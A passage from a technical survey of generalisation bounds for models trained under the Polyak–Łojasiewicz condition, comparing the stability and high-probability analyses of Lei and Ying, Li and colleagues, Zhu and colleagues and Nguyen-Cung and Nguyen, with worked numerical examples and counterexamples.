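 A non-negative L-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf, so an example with a small loss also has a small gradient. The squared length of the difference is therefore at most (4L/n²)[f(w_p^(i); z_i) + f(w_p^(i); z̃_i)]. The example z_i is new to w_p^(i) and z̃_i is part of its training set, so on average the two losses equal E F(w_p) and E F̂_S. Combining this with step 2 gives

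 E[F(w_p) − F̂_S] ≤ (2L/(nμ)) (E F(w_p) + E F̂_S).

4. *Solve for the population risk of the minimiser.* E F(w_p) appears on both sides. The condition L ≤ nμ/4 makes the factor 2L/(nμ) at most ½, so E F(w_p) ≤ 3E F̂_S. Substituting this on the right gives E[F(w_p) − F̂_S] ≤ 8L E[F̂_S]/(nμ).

5. *Return to the trained model.* The population risk is L-smooth too, which implies

 F(w_S) − F(w_p) ≤ ‖∇F(w_p)‖²/(2L) + L‖w_S − w_p‖².

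The gradient term is at most F(w_p) − F(w*), and its expectation is at most E[F(w_p) − F̂_S]. This doubles the constant in step 4 from 8 to 16. Quadratic growth bounds the squared distance by 2/μ times the optimisation error, which gives the other term of the theorem.

The proof compares only how well w_p and w_p^(i) fit the data, not the distance between them, so the theorem holds even when the loss has flat valleys or the minimisers don't match.

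Averaging PL over training sets relaxes it little if w may depend on the training set S. Lei and Ying allow this dependence, and step 2 needs it because it applies the inequality at w_p^(i), which depends on the data. If the averaged inequality holds for every choice of w(S), PL must hold with the same μ for almost every training set. To see why, suppose PL fails for some training sets that occur with positive probability. Let w(S) be a point where PL fails for those sets and a minimiser for all others. The averaged inequality then fails too. However, Lei and Ying note that PL is needed only near the minimisers, and that local values of L and μ can replace the global ones in steps 2 and 3.

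We can check the theorem on the one-number model from the earlier sections. With loss ½(w − z)² and examples of variance v, L and μ are both 1. After full training, E[F(w_S) − F̂_S] is exactly v/n. The theorem's bound is almost 8v/n, which has the right dependence on n but is almost eight times too large.

### The reading that overfitting never happens

Since E F̂_S is at most F(w*), the theorem also bounds the excess risk:

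E F(w_S) − F(w*) ≤ 16L F(w*)/(nμ) + 2L E[F_S(w_S) − F̂_S]/μ.

Only the optimisation term in the bound depends on training, so the bound keeps falling towards 16L F(w*)/(nμ) as the fit improves. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' bound for general convex losses is lowest at a particular stopping time.

Lei and Ying conclude that "overfitting will never happen in this case", which they attribute to implicit regularisation by the PL condition, comparable to the effect of strong convexity. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the population risk can rise while staying below a falling upper bound. In a short summary of the work, they advise running the algorithm until the optimisation error is at most 1/n. They also report an experiment in which the test error was still falling after 100 passes through the data.

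The bound gives a reason to train accurately. With 100,000 examples, a condition number L/μ of 100 and F(w*) = 0.1, the sampling term is 0.0016. An optimisation error of 0.001 can add as much as 0.2 to the bound, while an error of 0.00001, which is 1/n, can add at most 0.002. The bound multiplies the optimisation error by 2L/μ, whereas Bottou and Bousquet's analysis gives it a constant weight. The factor L/μ appears because the empirical risk may be almost flat in some direction, so a model can be far from every minimiser with little increase in training error. The population risk may be much steeper in that direction, with curvature up to L.

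### Models that fit the data exactly

When the model can interpolate, F̂_S is zero and the sampling term disappears. The printed corollary states that if L < nμ/2,

E F(w_S) ≤ (L/2μ) E F_S(w_S).

The loss (μ/2)‖w‖² contradicts this constant as well. The correct one follows from the proof. With F̂_S = 0, the inequality at the end of step 3 gives E F(w_p) ≤ (2L/(nμ)) E F(w_p), and since the factor is below 1, E F(w_p) must be zero. The non-negative function F then has its minimum at w_p, so its gradient vanishes there. Smoothness gives F(w_S) ≤ (L/2)‖w_S − w_p‖², and quadratic growth turns this into

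E F(w_S) ≤ (L/μ) E F_S(w_S).

In the example the two sides are equal, so no smaller constant can hold in general.

Any algorithm that drives the training error to zero exponentially fast now does the same for the test error. For stochastic gradient descent with step size η, smoothness gives

E F_S(w_{t+1}) ≤ E F_S(w_t) − η E‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² + (Lη²/2) E‖∇f(w_t; z)‖²,

where z is the example drawn at step t. PL makes the middle term at most −2ημ E F_S(w_t), and the inequality ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf makes the last term at most L²η² E F_S(w_t). With η = μ/L², each step multiplies the expected training error by at most 1 − μ²/L². After T steps,

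E F(w_T) ≤ (L/μ)(1 − μ²/L²)^T E F_S(w_0).

With a condition number of 10, each step removes at least 1% of the expected training error. After about 920 steps, the expected test error is at most a thousandth of the initial training error.

Bassily and colleagues proved exponential convergence only for the training error. According to Lei and Ying, the earlier exponential results for test error, by Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach and by Nitanda and Suzuki, concerned the share of misclassified examples. Those results required a margin between the classes and took effect only after many steps. Lei and Ying's bound applies to the loss itself from the start. They also prove a version under quadratic growth alone, with the factor 2L/μ, provided L ≤ nμ/4 and the model interpolates. Charles and Papailiopoulos had obtained stability of only order 1/√n under quadratic growth, but they did not assume smoothness.

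Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) object in *Beyond Lipschitz* that the interpolating case is trivial. The proof shows that w_p, a model chosen only for its fit to the training set, already has zero population risk. The corollary therefore covers only problems in which fitting the sample exactly gives perfect predictions on new data, and it adds only how fast training reaches such a model. The objection is sound. With label noise, no model has zero population risk, so an exact fit and L < nμ/2 cannot occur together.

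### Where the faster rate comes from

Lei and Ying present their result as an improvement from 1/√(nμ) to 1/(nμ). With nμ = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the guarantee falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Part of this gain comes from how the two papers convert stability into a statement about risk, since Charles and Papailiopoulos's stability is already of order 1/(nμ). For losses between 0 and M and pointwise hypothesis stability s, they use a standard result that with probability at least 1 − δ,

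F(w_S) ≤ F_S(w_S) + √((M² + 12Mns)/(2nδ)).

The square root turns 1/(nμ) into 1/√(nμ). It also turns the square root of the optimisation error, which s contains, into a fourth root.

A bound in expectation does not need this conversion. As in the stability identity, the left-out example is a fair test, so the expected population risk of training on n − 1 examples exceeds E F_S(w_S) by at most s. Lei and Ying have a separate theorem for losses that have bounded gradients but need not be smooth. Its bound also contains the fast term, 2G²/(nμ), plus a multiple of G√(ε/μ), where ε is now the expected optimisation error. Smoothness improves this bound in two ways, since the optimisation error enters linearly instead of through a square root and L E F̂_S replaces G².

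The new result bounds an expected value, which is a weaker kind of guarantee than a high-probability bound, but the comparison still holds when both are written as high-probability bounds. Excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds its expected value divided by δ with probability at most δ. The new result therefore gives a bound of order 1/(nμδ), which is below 1/√(nμδ) whenever nμδ is greater than 1.

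The new analysis also requires less accurate training. If nμ is again 10,000 and we ignore constants and L, the older bound reaches 0.01 once the optimisation error falls to 10⁻⁸μ, while the newer bound reaches 0.0001 at an error of 10⁻⁴μ.

A different combination of known results leads to the opposite advice about stopping. Yuan, Yan, Jin and Yang (2019) assumed PL but took their stability bound from Hardt and colleagues. As Lei and Ying restate it, the excess risk of stochastic gradient descent is then of order

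(μT)^(κ/(1+κ))/n + 1/(Tμ²), with κ = L/μ.

This bound rises again if training goes on too long. Suppose n is a million, L = 1 and μ = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the bound is lowest after about one pass through the data, where it equals 0.02. Lei and Ying's newer bound for the same algorithm is of order 1/(nμ) + 1/(Tμ³). It is still about 1 after one pass, reaches 0.02 after about 50 million steps, and eventually falls to 0.0001. Both bounds hold, so the risk lies below whichever is lower. The older bound rises because of the stability argument behind it, which is not evidence that the population risk rises.

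### How many steps the guarantee takes

Because the theorem holds for any algorithm, Lei and Ying can insert known optimisation rates into it. For stochastic gradient descent, Karimi and colleagues bound the optimisation error after T steps by a multiple of 1/(Tμ²). Multiplying by the theorem's factor of L/μ gives a term of order 1/(Tμ³), which matches the sampling term 1/(nμ) after about n/μ² steps.

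The older stability analysis needs about n²/μ steps for its weaker guarantee of 1/√(nμ). Charles and Papailiopoulos themselves list a count of order n/μ for stability of order 1/(nμ), which they obtain by requiring an optimisation error of order G²/(μn). But because of the square root in their stability bound, the error must be of order G²/(μn²), which again leads to n²/μ steps.

Variance-reduced methods need fewer steps. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has to shrink its step size because single-example gradients remain noisy even at a minimiser. The method SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient) periodically computes the full gradient at a reference point w_ref and then steps along

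∇f(w_t; z) − ∇f(w_ref; z) + ∇F_S(w_ref).

The noise in this estimate vanishes as both points approach a minimiser, so the step size can stay constant. SARAH and SpiderBoost use the previous iterate as the reference and update the gradient estimate recursively. SCSG and SNVRG are further variants. Lei and Ying give these counts of single-example gradients, ignoring constants:

| Method | Excess risk of order 1/(nμ) | Population risk r when F̂_S = 0 |
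|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | n/μ² | (1/μ²) log(1/(μr)) |
| SVRG, SCSG | (n + n^(2/3)/μ) log n | (n + n^(2/3)/μ) log(1/(μr)) |
| SARAH, SpiderBoost | (n + 1/μ²) log n | (n + 1/μ²) log(1/(μr)) |
| SNVRG | (n + √n/μ) log⁴ n | (n + √n/μ) log⁴(1/(μr)) |

With a million examples and μ = 0.01, stochastic gradient descent needs about 10 billion gradients to reach an excess risk of order 1/(nμ). SVRG needs about 28 million and SARAH about 14 million. SNVRG has a small factor in front of the logarithm, but the logarithm is raised to the fourth power, which brings the count to about 40 billion. The ranking changes when the model can interpolate. To reach a population risk of 0.0001, stochastic gradient descent then needs only about 140,000 gradients, less than one pass through the data, while SARAH still needs 14 million. This is because the single-example gradients are zero at the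 minimiser, which leaves little noise for the more elaborate methods to remove.

Lei and Ying also give a count of order (d/μ) log n steps for randomised coordinate descent, which updates one parameter at a time. Each step uses a derivative that involves all n examples, so this count is not directly comparable with the others.

A slightly stronger condition than PL reduces the count for stochastic gradient descent from n/μ² to n/μ. This condition, the restricted secant inequality, requires the downhill direction to point towards the nearest minimiser to a sufficient degree:

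⟨∇F_S(w), w − w_p⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w_p‖².

The proof can then track the distance to the minimisers directly instead of deriving it from the optimisation error, which saves a factor of 1/μ.

These comparisons rank algorithms by how quickly they reduce the training error. Two algorithms that reach the same optimisation error receive the same guarantee, even if they arrive at different minimisers. Charles and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their bounds cannot explain why small-batch training often gives neural networks better test results than large-batch training.

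### Full-batch gradient descent

Nikolakakis and colleagues derive a related bound from the distance between trained models. Let s now stand for the expected squared distance between the models trained on S and S^(i), and write ε for the expected optimisation error and F̂ for E F̂_S. For any deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of the examples, smoothness gives

expected gap ≤ 2√(2L(ε + F̂)s) + 2Ls.

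Under PL they bound s and obtain, with A = E[F_S(w_p) + F(w_p)],

expected excess risk ≤ 8L√(A(ε + F̂))/(nμ) + 8√(2LεF̂/μ) + 16L²A/(n²μ²) + 45Lε/μ.

This bound also falls as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 and F̂ > 0, its leading term is of order 1/(nμ), as in Lei and Ying's theorem. The bound is weaker than theirs if ε and F̂ are both positive, because it then contains the square root of ε. With L/μ = 100, F̂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.00001, the square-root term alone is about 0.11, while the optimisation term in Lei and Ying's corrected theorem is 0.002.

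The bound holds without a condition such as L ≤ nμ/4, but A includes the population risk at the empirical minimiser, which is the kind of quantity a generalisation bound is supposed to control. In the interpolating case (F̂ = 0), with training run to the end, the bound becomes circular and reduces to E F(w_p) ≤ 16(L/(nμ))² E F(w_p). If L is below nμ/4, the population risk at w_p must be zero. Otherwise, the inequality is uninformative. Nikolakakis and colleagues call such results trivial, including their own PL bound.

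Their proof also has a gap when there are many minimisers. To bound s, they apply quadratic growth to the distance between w_p and w_p^(i). Quadratic growth bounds only the distance from w_p^(i) to the nearest minimiser of F_S, and w_p may be a different minimiser. The step is valid if the minimiser is unique or if neighbouring minimisers match in the sense of Charles and Papailiopoulos. Lei and Ying's proof avoids this by comparing losses.

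Nikolakakis and colleagues' results are more informative for strongly convex objectives. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the loss on every example is strongly convex, but for full gradient descent, only the average loss over the training set has to be. Removing one example from that average lowers the strong-convexity constant from μ to no less than μ − L/n. After (L/μ + 1) log(n)/2 steps, the bound on the excess risk is of order √(log n)/n. With a million examples and a condition number L/μ of 100, that is about 700 steps.

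With noisy labels, however, the bound rises roughly like √T if training continues far beyond that point, because it sums the squared gradients of single examples over the whole run. These gradients do not vanish at the minimiser when the model cannot fit every example. Lei and Ying's theorem also covers strongly convex objectives when L ≤ nμ/4, and its bound does not rise, because it depends only on where training ends.

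## What do gradient-based and high-probability analyses add?

Lei and Ying's theorem bounds the expected excess risk, which is an average over all possible training sets. Someone who trains one model on one data set needs a bound that applies to that run. Markov's inequality gives one, but it divides the original bound by δ, the probability that the guarantee fails. If δ is one in a million, the new bound is a million times larger. High-probability analyses replace the factor 1/δ with a power of log(1/δ). For the same δ, log(1/δ) is about 14, and its cube is about 2,600.

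These analyses compare the gradients of the empirical and population risks, because bounding the generalisation gap directly cannot give a fast rate. Even for a model whose parameters are fixed in advance, the two risks typically differ by an amount of order 1/√n, because some samples happen to be easier than others. However, an easy sample lowers the empirical risk of all good models by nearly the same amount, so it has little effect on which of them has the lowest empirical risk. Comparing gradients removes this shared shift, because adding the same constant to every model's risk does not change the gradient.

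### From excess risk to gradients

Li and colleagues apply the PL inequality to the population risk, whereas Lei and Ying apply it to the empirical risk. It bounds the excess risk by a squared gradient:

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ).

The population gradient is unknown, but it splits into a part that training controls and a part that depends on the sample:

‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2‖∇F_S(w)‖² + 2‖∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w)‖².

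Smoothness bounds the first term by 4L times the optimisation error. The second contains the gradient deviation, the difference between the population and empirical gradients. Li and colleagues call this term the generalisation error, but it differs from the generalisation gap F(w) − F_S(w).

In linear regression we can write the deviation out exactly. Suppose y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + e, where the label noise e has mean zero and is independent of x. Let C_pop = E xxᵀ be the population version of the empirical covariance C. Then

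∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w) = (C_pop − C)(w − w*) + (1/n) Σ e_i x_i.

The first part is proportional to the distance from w*, so it shrinks as training approaches w*. The second part comes from label noise and stays the same throughout training.

### Why the deviation shrinks near the best model

Li and colleagues extend this pattern to general smooth losses with a technique from Xu and Zeevi called localised uniform convergence. Ordinary uniform convergence bounds the deviation by its largest value over a whole region, which is of order LR√(d/n) for a region of radius R. The localised version gives each model a bound that depends on its own distance from w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, all models in the region satisfy

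‖∇F(w) − ∇F_S(w)‖ ≤ a·max(‖w − w*‖, 1/n) + N.

Here a is of order L√(d/n), up to a slowly growing logarithm. N is the noise at w*,

N = B log(4/δ)/n + √(2V log(4/δ)/n),

where V = E‖∇f(w*; z)‖² and B limits how heavy the tails of these gradients can be.

PL on the population risk now turns distance back into a gradient, in three steps.

1. PL and quadratic growth together give μ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖.
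2. If the training set is large enough that a ≤ μ/2, the deviation is at most ½‖∇F(w)‖ + μ/(2n) + N.
3. Since ‖∇F(w)‖ is at most ‖∇F_S(w)‖ plus the deviation, moving ½‖∇F(w)‖ to the left side gives

 ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ 2‖∇F_S(w)‖ + μ/n + 2N.

The bound on the deviation becomes ‖∇F_S(w)‖ + μ/n + 2N. More accurate training shrinks ‖∇F_S(w)‖, so it lowers the bounds on both terms of the split. The actual deviation may not shrink, however, because in the one-number model from earlier sections it equals z̄ − m for every w, where z̄ is the training average and m is the true mean.

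Li and colleagues state their final result only up to constants. Following the constants through their proof, and using V ≤ 2LF(w*), gives

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ (16L/μ)(F_S(w) − F̂_S) + 32L F(w*) log(4/δ)/(μn) + [2μ + 8B² log²(4/δ)/μ]/n².

The first two terms have the same form as Lei and Ying's bound, with a factor of order L/μ on the optimisation error and a sampling term of order L F(w*)/(μn). The new bound holds with high probability instead of on average, but it needs many more examples. The condition a ≤ μ/2 requires n to exceed a constant times (L/μ)²d, so n must exceed d. With a condition number of 100 and 1,000 parameters, this requires at least 10 million examples, whereas Lei and Ying's condition L ≤ nμ/4 requires only 400.

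The proof also has a gap when the population risk has several minimisers. The concentration inequality behind N applies to one fixed w*, but step 1 uses the minimiser nearest to w, which depends on the training set.

### What Li and colleagues prove about training time

Their Theorem 2 applies this to stochastic gradient descent when both risks satisfy PL. The step sizes are 2/(μ(t + t_0)), where t_0 is at least 4L/μ. Instead of a fixed bound on the gradients, the theorem needs a bound only on the gradient times the square root of the step size, so the gradients may grow like √t. The variance of the gradient noise must also be bounded. With high probability, the optimisation error is then of order log T/T, with a further factor of log³(1/δ). After about n² steps, and leaving out factors of log(1/δ), the excess risk of the last iterate is of order

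log n/n² + F(w*)/n.

Li and colleagues conclude that under these conditions "the overfitting phenomenon would not happen" and the early-stopping trade-off does not arise. Their proof, like Lei and Ying's, shows that an upper bound falls.

The n² steps are worth taking only when F(w*) is tiny. With 10,000 examples and F(w*) = 0.1, the first term is about 10⁻⁷ and the second is 10⁻⁵. Ignoring constants, the optimisation error falls to the size of the second term after about 1.4 million steps, or 140 passes through the data. Training for the full 100 million steps takes about 70 times as long and only halves the bound.

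PL on the population risk alone is enough for a slower version of the theorem. The step sizes shrink like t^(−1/2), the guarantee is for an average of the excess risk over the run, and reaching order 1/n² + F(w*)/n takes about n⁴ steps. Population PL is enough because the bound on ‖∇F(w)‖ involves only the empirical gradient. If ∇F_S(w) = 0, then w has nearly the lowest possible population risk, even if it is not a global minimiser of the empirical risk. PL on the empirical risk mainly makes training faster.

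Li and colleagues obtain the same order for a stochastic version of Nesterov's accelerated method, so momentum does not improve the rate, and they need the stronger assumption that all gradients are bounded. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of convex losses, acceleration made the stability bound grow faster with training, but here both terms fall with T.

### Replacing the number of parameters with stability

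The factor d comes from controlling the gradient deviation for all models in a d-dimensional region at once. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, control it only at the trained model, using a version of algorithmic stability for gradients. They call an algorithm β-uniformly stable in gradients if replacing one training example changes the gradient of the loss on any example z by at most β:

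‖∇f(w_S; z) − ∇f(w_{S^(i)}; z)‖ ≤ β.

With high probability and up to constants, the gradient deviation at w_S is then at most

√(V_S log(1/δ)/n) + β log n log(1/δ) + G log(1/δ)/n,

where V_S is the mean squared gradient of the trained model on a fresh example. An earlier bound by Fan and Lei had the largest possible gradient G in place of √V_S. The difference matters because a non-negative smooth loss satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf, so V_S is at most 2L F(w_S). As training lowers the population risk, the bound on the deviation falls too. This plays the role that distance from w* plays in the localised argument, without involving d.

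Under PL on the population risk, and with n ≥ 16(L/μ)² log(6/δ), the excess risk is at most of order

‖∇F_S(w_S)‖² + F(w*) log(1/δ)/n + log²(1/δ)/n² + β² log² n log²(1/δ).

β must be of order 1/n to give a rate of 1/n² when F(w*) is small. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is for losses that are strongly convex on every example. Exact minimisers have β ≤ 4GL/(nμ), and gradient descent with step size 1/L has β ≤ 2GL/(nμ) after any number of steps. For stochastic gradient descent with optimisation error ε, the bound is 4GL/(nμ) + 2L√(2ε/μ), so stability improves as training proceeds. Gradient descent then reaches the 1/n² rate in about log n steps, and stochastic gradient descent in about n². Strong convexity and bounded gradients can hold together only on a bounded region, so the proof also requires the minimisers to lie in the interior of that region, which ensures that the gradient vanishes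 at them.

The logarithmic factors are large in practice. For stochastic gradient descent, the term that Zhu and colleagues describe as order 1/n² is log⁴ n log⁵(1/δ)/n². With δ = 0.01 and constants ignored, it is smaller than 1/n only with more than about 300 million training examples.

### Unstable minimisers with small excess risk

The version published in 2025, which adds Yi as an author, assumes PL on both risks instead of strong convexity in its theorem for exact minimisers. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, disprove this theorem and the stability lemma it relies on. Their counterexamples are not strongly convex, so they do not affect the 2024 results for strongly convex losses.

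In the counterexample to the lemma, the minimisers form a curved valley. The parameters are a point x in the plane and an angle θ, and each example z is 0 or 1. The loss is ½‖x − zφ(θ)‖², where φ(θ) is the point at angle θ on the unit circle. Every pair (x, θ) with x = z̄φ(θ) minimises the empirical risk, where z̄ is the average of the training examples.

Suppose the algorithm chooses θ = 0 when the first training example is 0, and θ = π when it is 1. If all n examples are 0 and the first changes to 1, the solution jumps to the opposite side of the circle. The gradient on a test example with z = 1 then changes by 2 − 1/n, whereas the lemma would bound the change by 100/n. The change in angle does not affect the trained model's loss, which is ½(z̄ − z)² at every angle. The mistaken proof used the distance to the minimiser that the algorithm selected, but PL limits only the distance to the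 nearest one.

Their second counterexample concerns training with constraints. The model has 2n parameters v_j, each between −1 and 1, and one further parameter u between 0 and 1. Each example is an index j drawn uniformly from 1 to 2n, and its loss is 1 − u + (1 − v_j)²/4. The derivative with respect to u is always −1, so the gradient never vanishes. Since the loss is also bounded, the ordinary PL inequality holds with μ = 1/4.

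An algorithm can reach zero empirical risk by setting u = 1, v_j = 1 for every index it has seen and v_j = −1 for the rest. At least half the indices are unseen, and the loss on each is 1, so the population risk is at least ½. On a constrained region, the PL condition must use a measure of slope that is zero at minimisers on the boundary. Li and colleagues' sample-size condition excludes this example because d exceeds n.

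### A bound for every empirical minimiser

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also prove a positive result that assumes neither stability nor any curvature of the population risk. The parameters are unconstrained, each loss is non-negative and L-smooth, and the empirical risk satisfies PL with the same μ for almost every training set. The gradients at one population minimiser w* have norm at most G, and v is their variance. If n ≥ 4L/μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every minimiser ŵ of the empirical risk satisfies

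F(ŵ) − F(w*) ≤ 14Lv log(6/δ)/(μ²n) + 10LG² log²(6/δ)/(μ²n²).

The sample-size condition is the same as Lei and Ying's, and the dimension does not appear. The proof has three steps.

1. *Compare two minimisers of the same empirical risk.* Let ŵ and u both minimise F_S, and replace z_i with a new example z. Since ∇F_S(ŵ) = 0, the new empirical gradient at ŵ is [∇f(ŵ; z) − ∇f(ŵ; z_i)]/n. PL and ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf put ŵ within (2L/(μn²))[f(ŵ; z) + f(ŵ; z_i)] of the new minimum value. The model u cannot be below that minimum. Multiplying by n and averaging over z and i gives

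 F(ŵ) − F(u) ≤ (2L/(μn))(F(ŵ) + F̂_S).

2. *Find one good minimiser.* By PL, some minimiser of F_S lies within about ‖∇F_S(w*)‖/μ of w*. This gradient is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, so its squared length is typically v/n. By smoothness, the excess risk of this minimiser is then of order Lv/(μ²n).

3. *Extend the bound to the others.* Taking the good minimiser as u in step 1 bounds the excess risk of every other minimiser.

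Steps 1 and 3 resemble Lei and Ying's argument, but they hold for a single training set rather than on average over training sets. The proof applies concentration inequalities only at the fixed point w*, so it doesn't need a uniform bound over a d-dimensional region.

The result extends to unfinished training. For gradient descent with step size 1/L, the two terms double, and the bound gains

(2L/μ)(1 − μ/L)^T (F_S(w_0) − F̂_S).

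With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for all values of T simultaneously, so it still applies if someone watches the run and decides when to stop. The proof covers any model, with 2L/μ times the model's optimisation error as the last term. The factor 2L/μ also appears in the corrected version of Lei and Ying's theorem.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's high-probability bound has an additional factor of L/μ in its sampling term, so it is better than Lei and Ying's bound with Markov's inequality only when δ is small. For exact minimisers with 100,000 examples, L = G = 1, μ = 0.1, v = 0.1 and F(w*) = 0.05, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound is about 0.009 at δ = 0.01, while Lei and Ying's is 0.008. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the bounds are about 0.02 and 80, respectively.

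Requiring PL for almost every training set is a strong condition. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that the loss on almost every single example must then satisfy PL too, since otherwise a training set containing only examples that violate PL would have positive probability. Linear regression with inputs from a continuous distribution in the plane does not meet the requirement for any μ > 0. There is always a small chance that all the inputs are almost parallel, which makes the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of C arbitrarily small.

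They obtain a related result under quadratic growth, for losses that need not be smooth but have gradients of norm at most G. With ε for the optimisation error, the excess risk is at most

1310G² log(e²/δ)/(μn) + G√(2ε/μ).

Charles and Papailiopoulos proved a stability bound of order 1/√n under quadratic growth, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen improve it to order 1/n with a better proof. If two models are a distance r apart, replacing one training example changes the difference between their empirical risks by at most 2Gr/n. When r is the distance from an old minimiser to the nearest new one, quadratic growth gives (μ/2)r² ≤ 2Gr/n, so r is at most 4G/(μn).

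### Why the 1/n² rate needs low noise

A one-parameter model with loss ½(w − z)², where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, has the most favourable curvature possible, because every loss is smooth and strongly convex with L = μ = 1. The empirical minimiser is the sample mean z̄ of n draws, and its excess risk is z̄²/2, which averages 1/(2n). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that this excess risk is at least 1/(4n) with probability at least 1/12. So no theorem that covers this problem can guarantee excess risk of order 1/n² with a failure probability below 1/12.

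The theorems can give the faster rate of order 1/n² because their terms of order 1/n are multiplied by F(w*) or by the gradient variance v, which may also be of order 1/n. But F(w*) and v are properties of the problem and do not change as the data set grows. A condition such as F(w*) = O(1/n) therefore describes a sequence of problems in which larger data sets come with cleaner labels.

The valley example gives such a sequence if z equals 1 with probability 1/n. The lowest population risk is then about 1/(2n), and the expected excess risk is about 1/(2n²). If v is exactly zero, the gradients at w* are zero on almost every example. G can then be zero too, which makes the bound for exact minimisers zero. For a single fixed problem, the bound is therefore either of order 1/n or zero.

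Lei and Ying's theorem gives the same rate in expectation under low noise, because its sampling term is at most 16L F(w*)/(nμ), which is 16L/(μn²) when F(w*) = 1/n. The later analyses add the high-probability guarantee.

### Which rising terms come from the proof

According to Li and colleagues, Lei and Tang (2021) analysed stochastic gradient descent under PL and obtained a statistical term that grows during training. Their final rate is of order d log² n/n, with further factors of log(1/δ). An argument based on ordinary uniform convergence produces this kind of growth. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, Li and colleagues' bound on the length of the parameter vector grows like √(log T). Across a region of that radius, the squared gradient deviation can be of order L²d log T/n, which rises slowly with T. The localised argument instead uses the distance from w*, which shrinks during training.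 Both analyses cover the same algorithm under the same kind of curvature, so the growth in the statistical term comes from the proof.

Stability analysis can also produce a bound with a term that grows during training. For smooth non-convex losses, Zhu and colleagues point out that known methods show only that β is of order T/n, which gives their excess-risk bound a term of order T²/n². If the optimisation error falls like 1/T, the bound is lowest after about n^(2/3) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million examples, that means stopping after 1% of the first pass. The valley example shows that gradients can be unstable without harming predictions, so this advice to stop early also reflects the method of proof.

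Without PL, a small gradient no longer implies that the model is close to w*, so the localised argument cannot rely on that distance shrinking. Li and colleagues' bound for Nesterov's method on general non-convex objectives, described earlier, has a statistical term of order √T d/n.

In the table, the rates apply after enough training and leave out constants, L/μ and powers of log(1/δ).

| Result | Condition on F | Condition on F_S | Examples needed | Rate | Falls with T? |
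|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and Ying, in expectation | none | PL | 4L/μ | F(w*)/n | yes |
| Li and colleagues, last iterate | PL | PL | order (L/μ)²d | log n/n² + F(w*)/n | yes |
| Li and colleagues, average over the run | PL | none | order (L/μ)²d | 1/n² + F(w*)/n | yes |
| Li and colleagues, Nesterov's method without PL | none | none | none | √(d/n), for the squared gradient | no |
| Zhu and colleagues, gradient descent | strongly convex | strongly convex | order (L/μ)² | log² n/n² + F(w*)/n | yes |
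| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, smooth losses | none | PL | 4L/μ | 1/n² + v/n | yes |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, bounded gradients | none | quadratic growth | none | 1/n | yes |

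## Does the test error itself keep falling, or only its upper bound?

The theorems in the last two sections show that an upper bound on the population risk falls as training becomes more accurate. The risk itself can rise while the bound falls, and this happens in the simplest problem that satisfies the PL inequality.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose a scientist measures an unknown quantity θ n times, with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². We can train the one-number model from earlier sections by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It starts at w = 0 and moves towards the average z̄ of the measurements. After time t it has reached w = u z̄, where u = 1 − e^(−t) is the fraction of the way trained. As before, the squared bias falls and the variance rises, and together they give

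expected excess risk = ½[(1 − u)²θ² + u²σ²/n].

This is smallest at

u = θ²/(θ² + σ²/n),

which is below 1 whenever there is noise. The last part of training therefore always raises the expected risk. Here L = μ = 1, so the condition L ≤ nμ/4 holds once n is at least 4. Since Lei and Ying state their theorem for any algorithm, it covers this one.

The effect persists when the starting point is random, even in the earlier section's case where training from start to finish lowers both bias and variance. In the formula, θ² becomes the mean squared distance between the starting point and θ, and the best u is still below 1.

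Full training does more harm when the signal is weaker relative to the noise. The excess risk after full training is σ²/(2n), which is 1 + σ²/(nθ²) times the lowest value. With σ = 1, θ = 1 and n = 100, full training makes the excess risk 1% higher than at the best stopping point. With σ = 1, θ² = 0.04 and n = 25, the best stopping point is halfway, and full training doubles the excess risk from 0.01 to 0.02. The table compares the 25-measurement case with Lei and Ying's bound, using the corrected constant.

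| Fraction trained, u | Expected optimisation error | Expected excess risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

In the second half of training, the bound falls by 0.02 while the excess risk rises by 0.01. The fully trained model is no better on average than the untrained one. By the end of training, only the sampling term of the bound remains, which is about 0.31. Because excess risk is never negative, the theorem allows full training to do worse than stopping earlier, but by no more than this amount.

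Full training does little harm when data are plentiful. For fixed θ and σ, its excess risk is higher than at the best stopping point by about σ⁴/(2n²θ²). This gap shrinks like 1/n², whereas the excess risk shrinks like 1/n.

These are averages over training sets. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and θ = 0.2, again with 25 measurements. In half of all training sets, z̄ exceeds θ, so the risk falls until w reaches θ and then rises. In another 34%, z̄ lies between 0 and θ, and the risk falls throughout. In the remaining 16%, z̄ is negative, and the risk rises from the first step.

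The example also bears on the statement by Li and colleagues that, because both risks satisfy PL, overfitting would not happen. With bounded noise and enough measurements, this problem meets their conditions too. If θ² is below σ²/n, any algorithm that starts at zero and converges to z̄ ends with a higher expected risk than it started with. Their theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, whose sampling noise shrinks late in training and can mask such a rise.

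### Least squares and ridge regression

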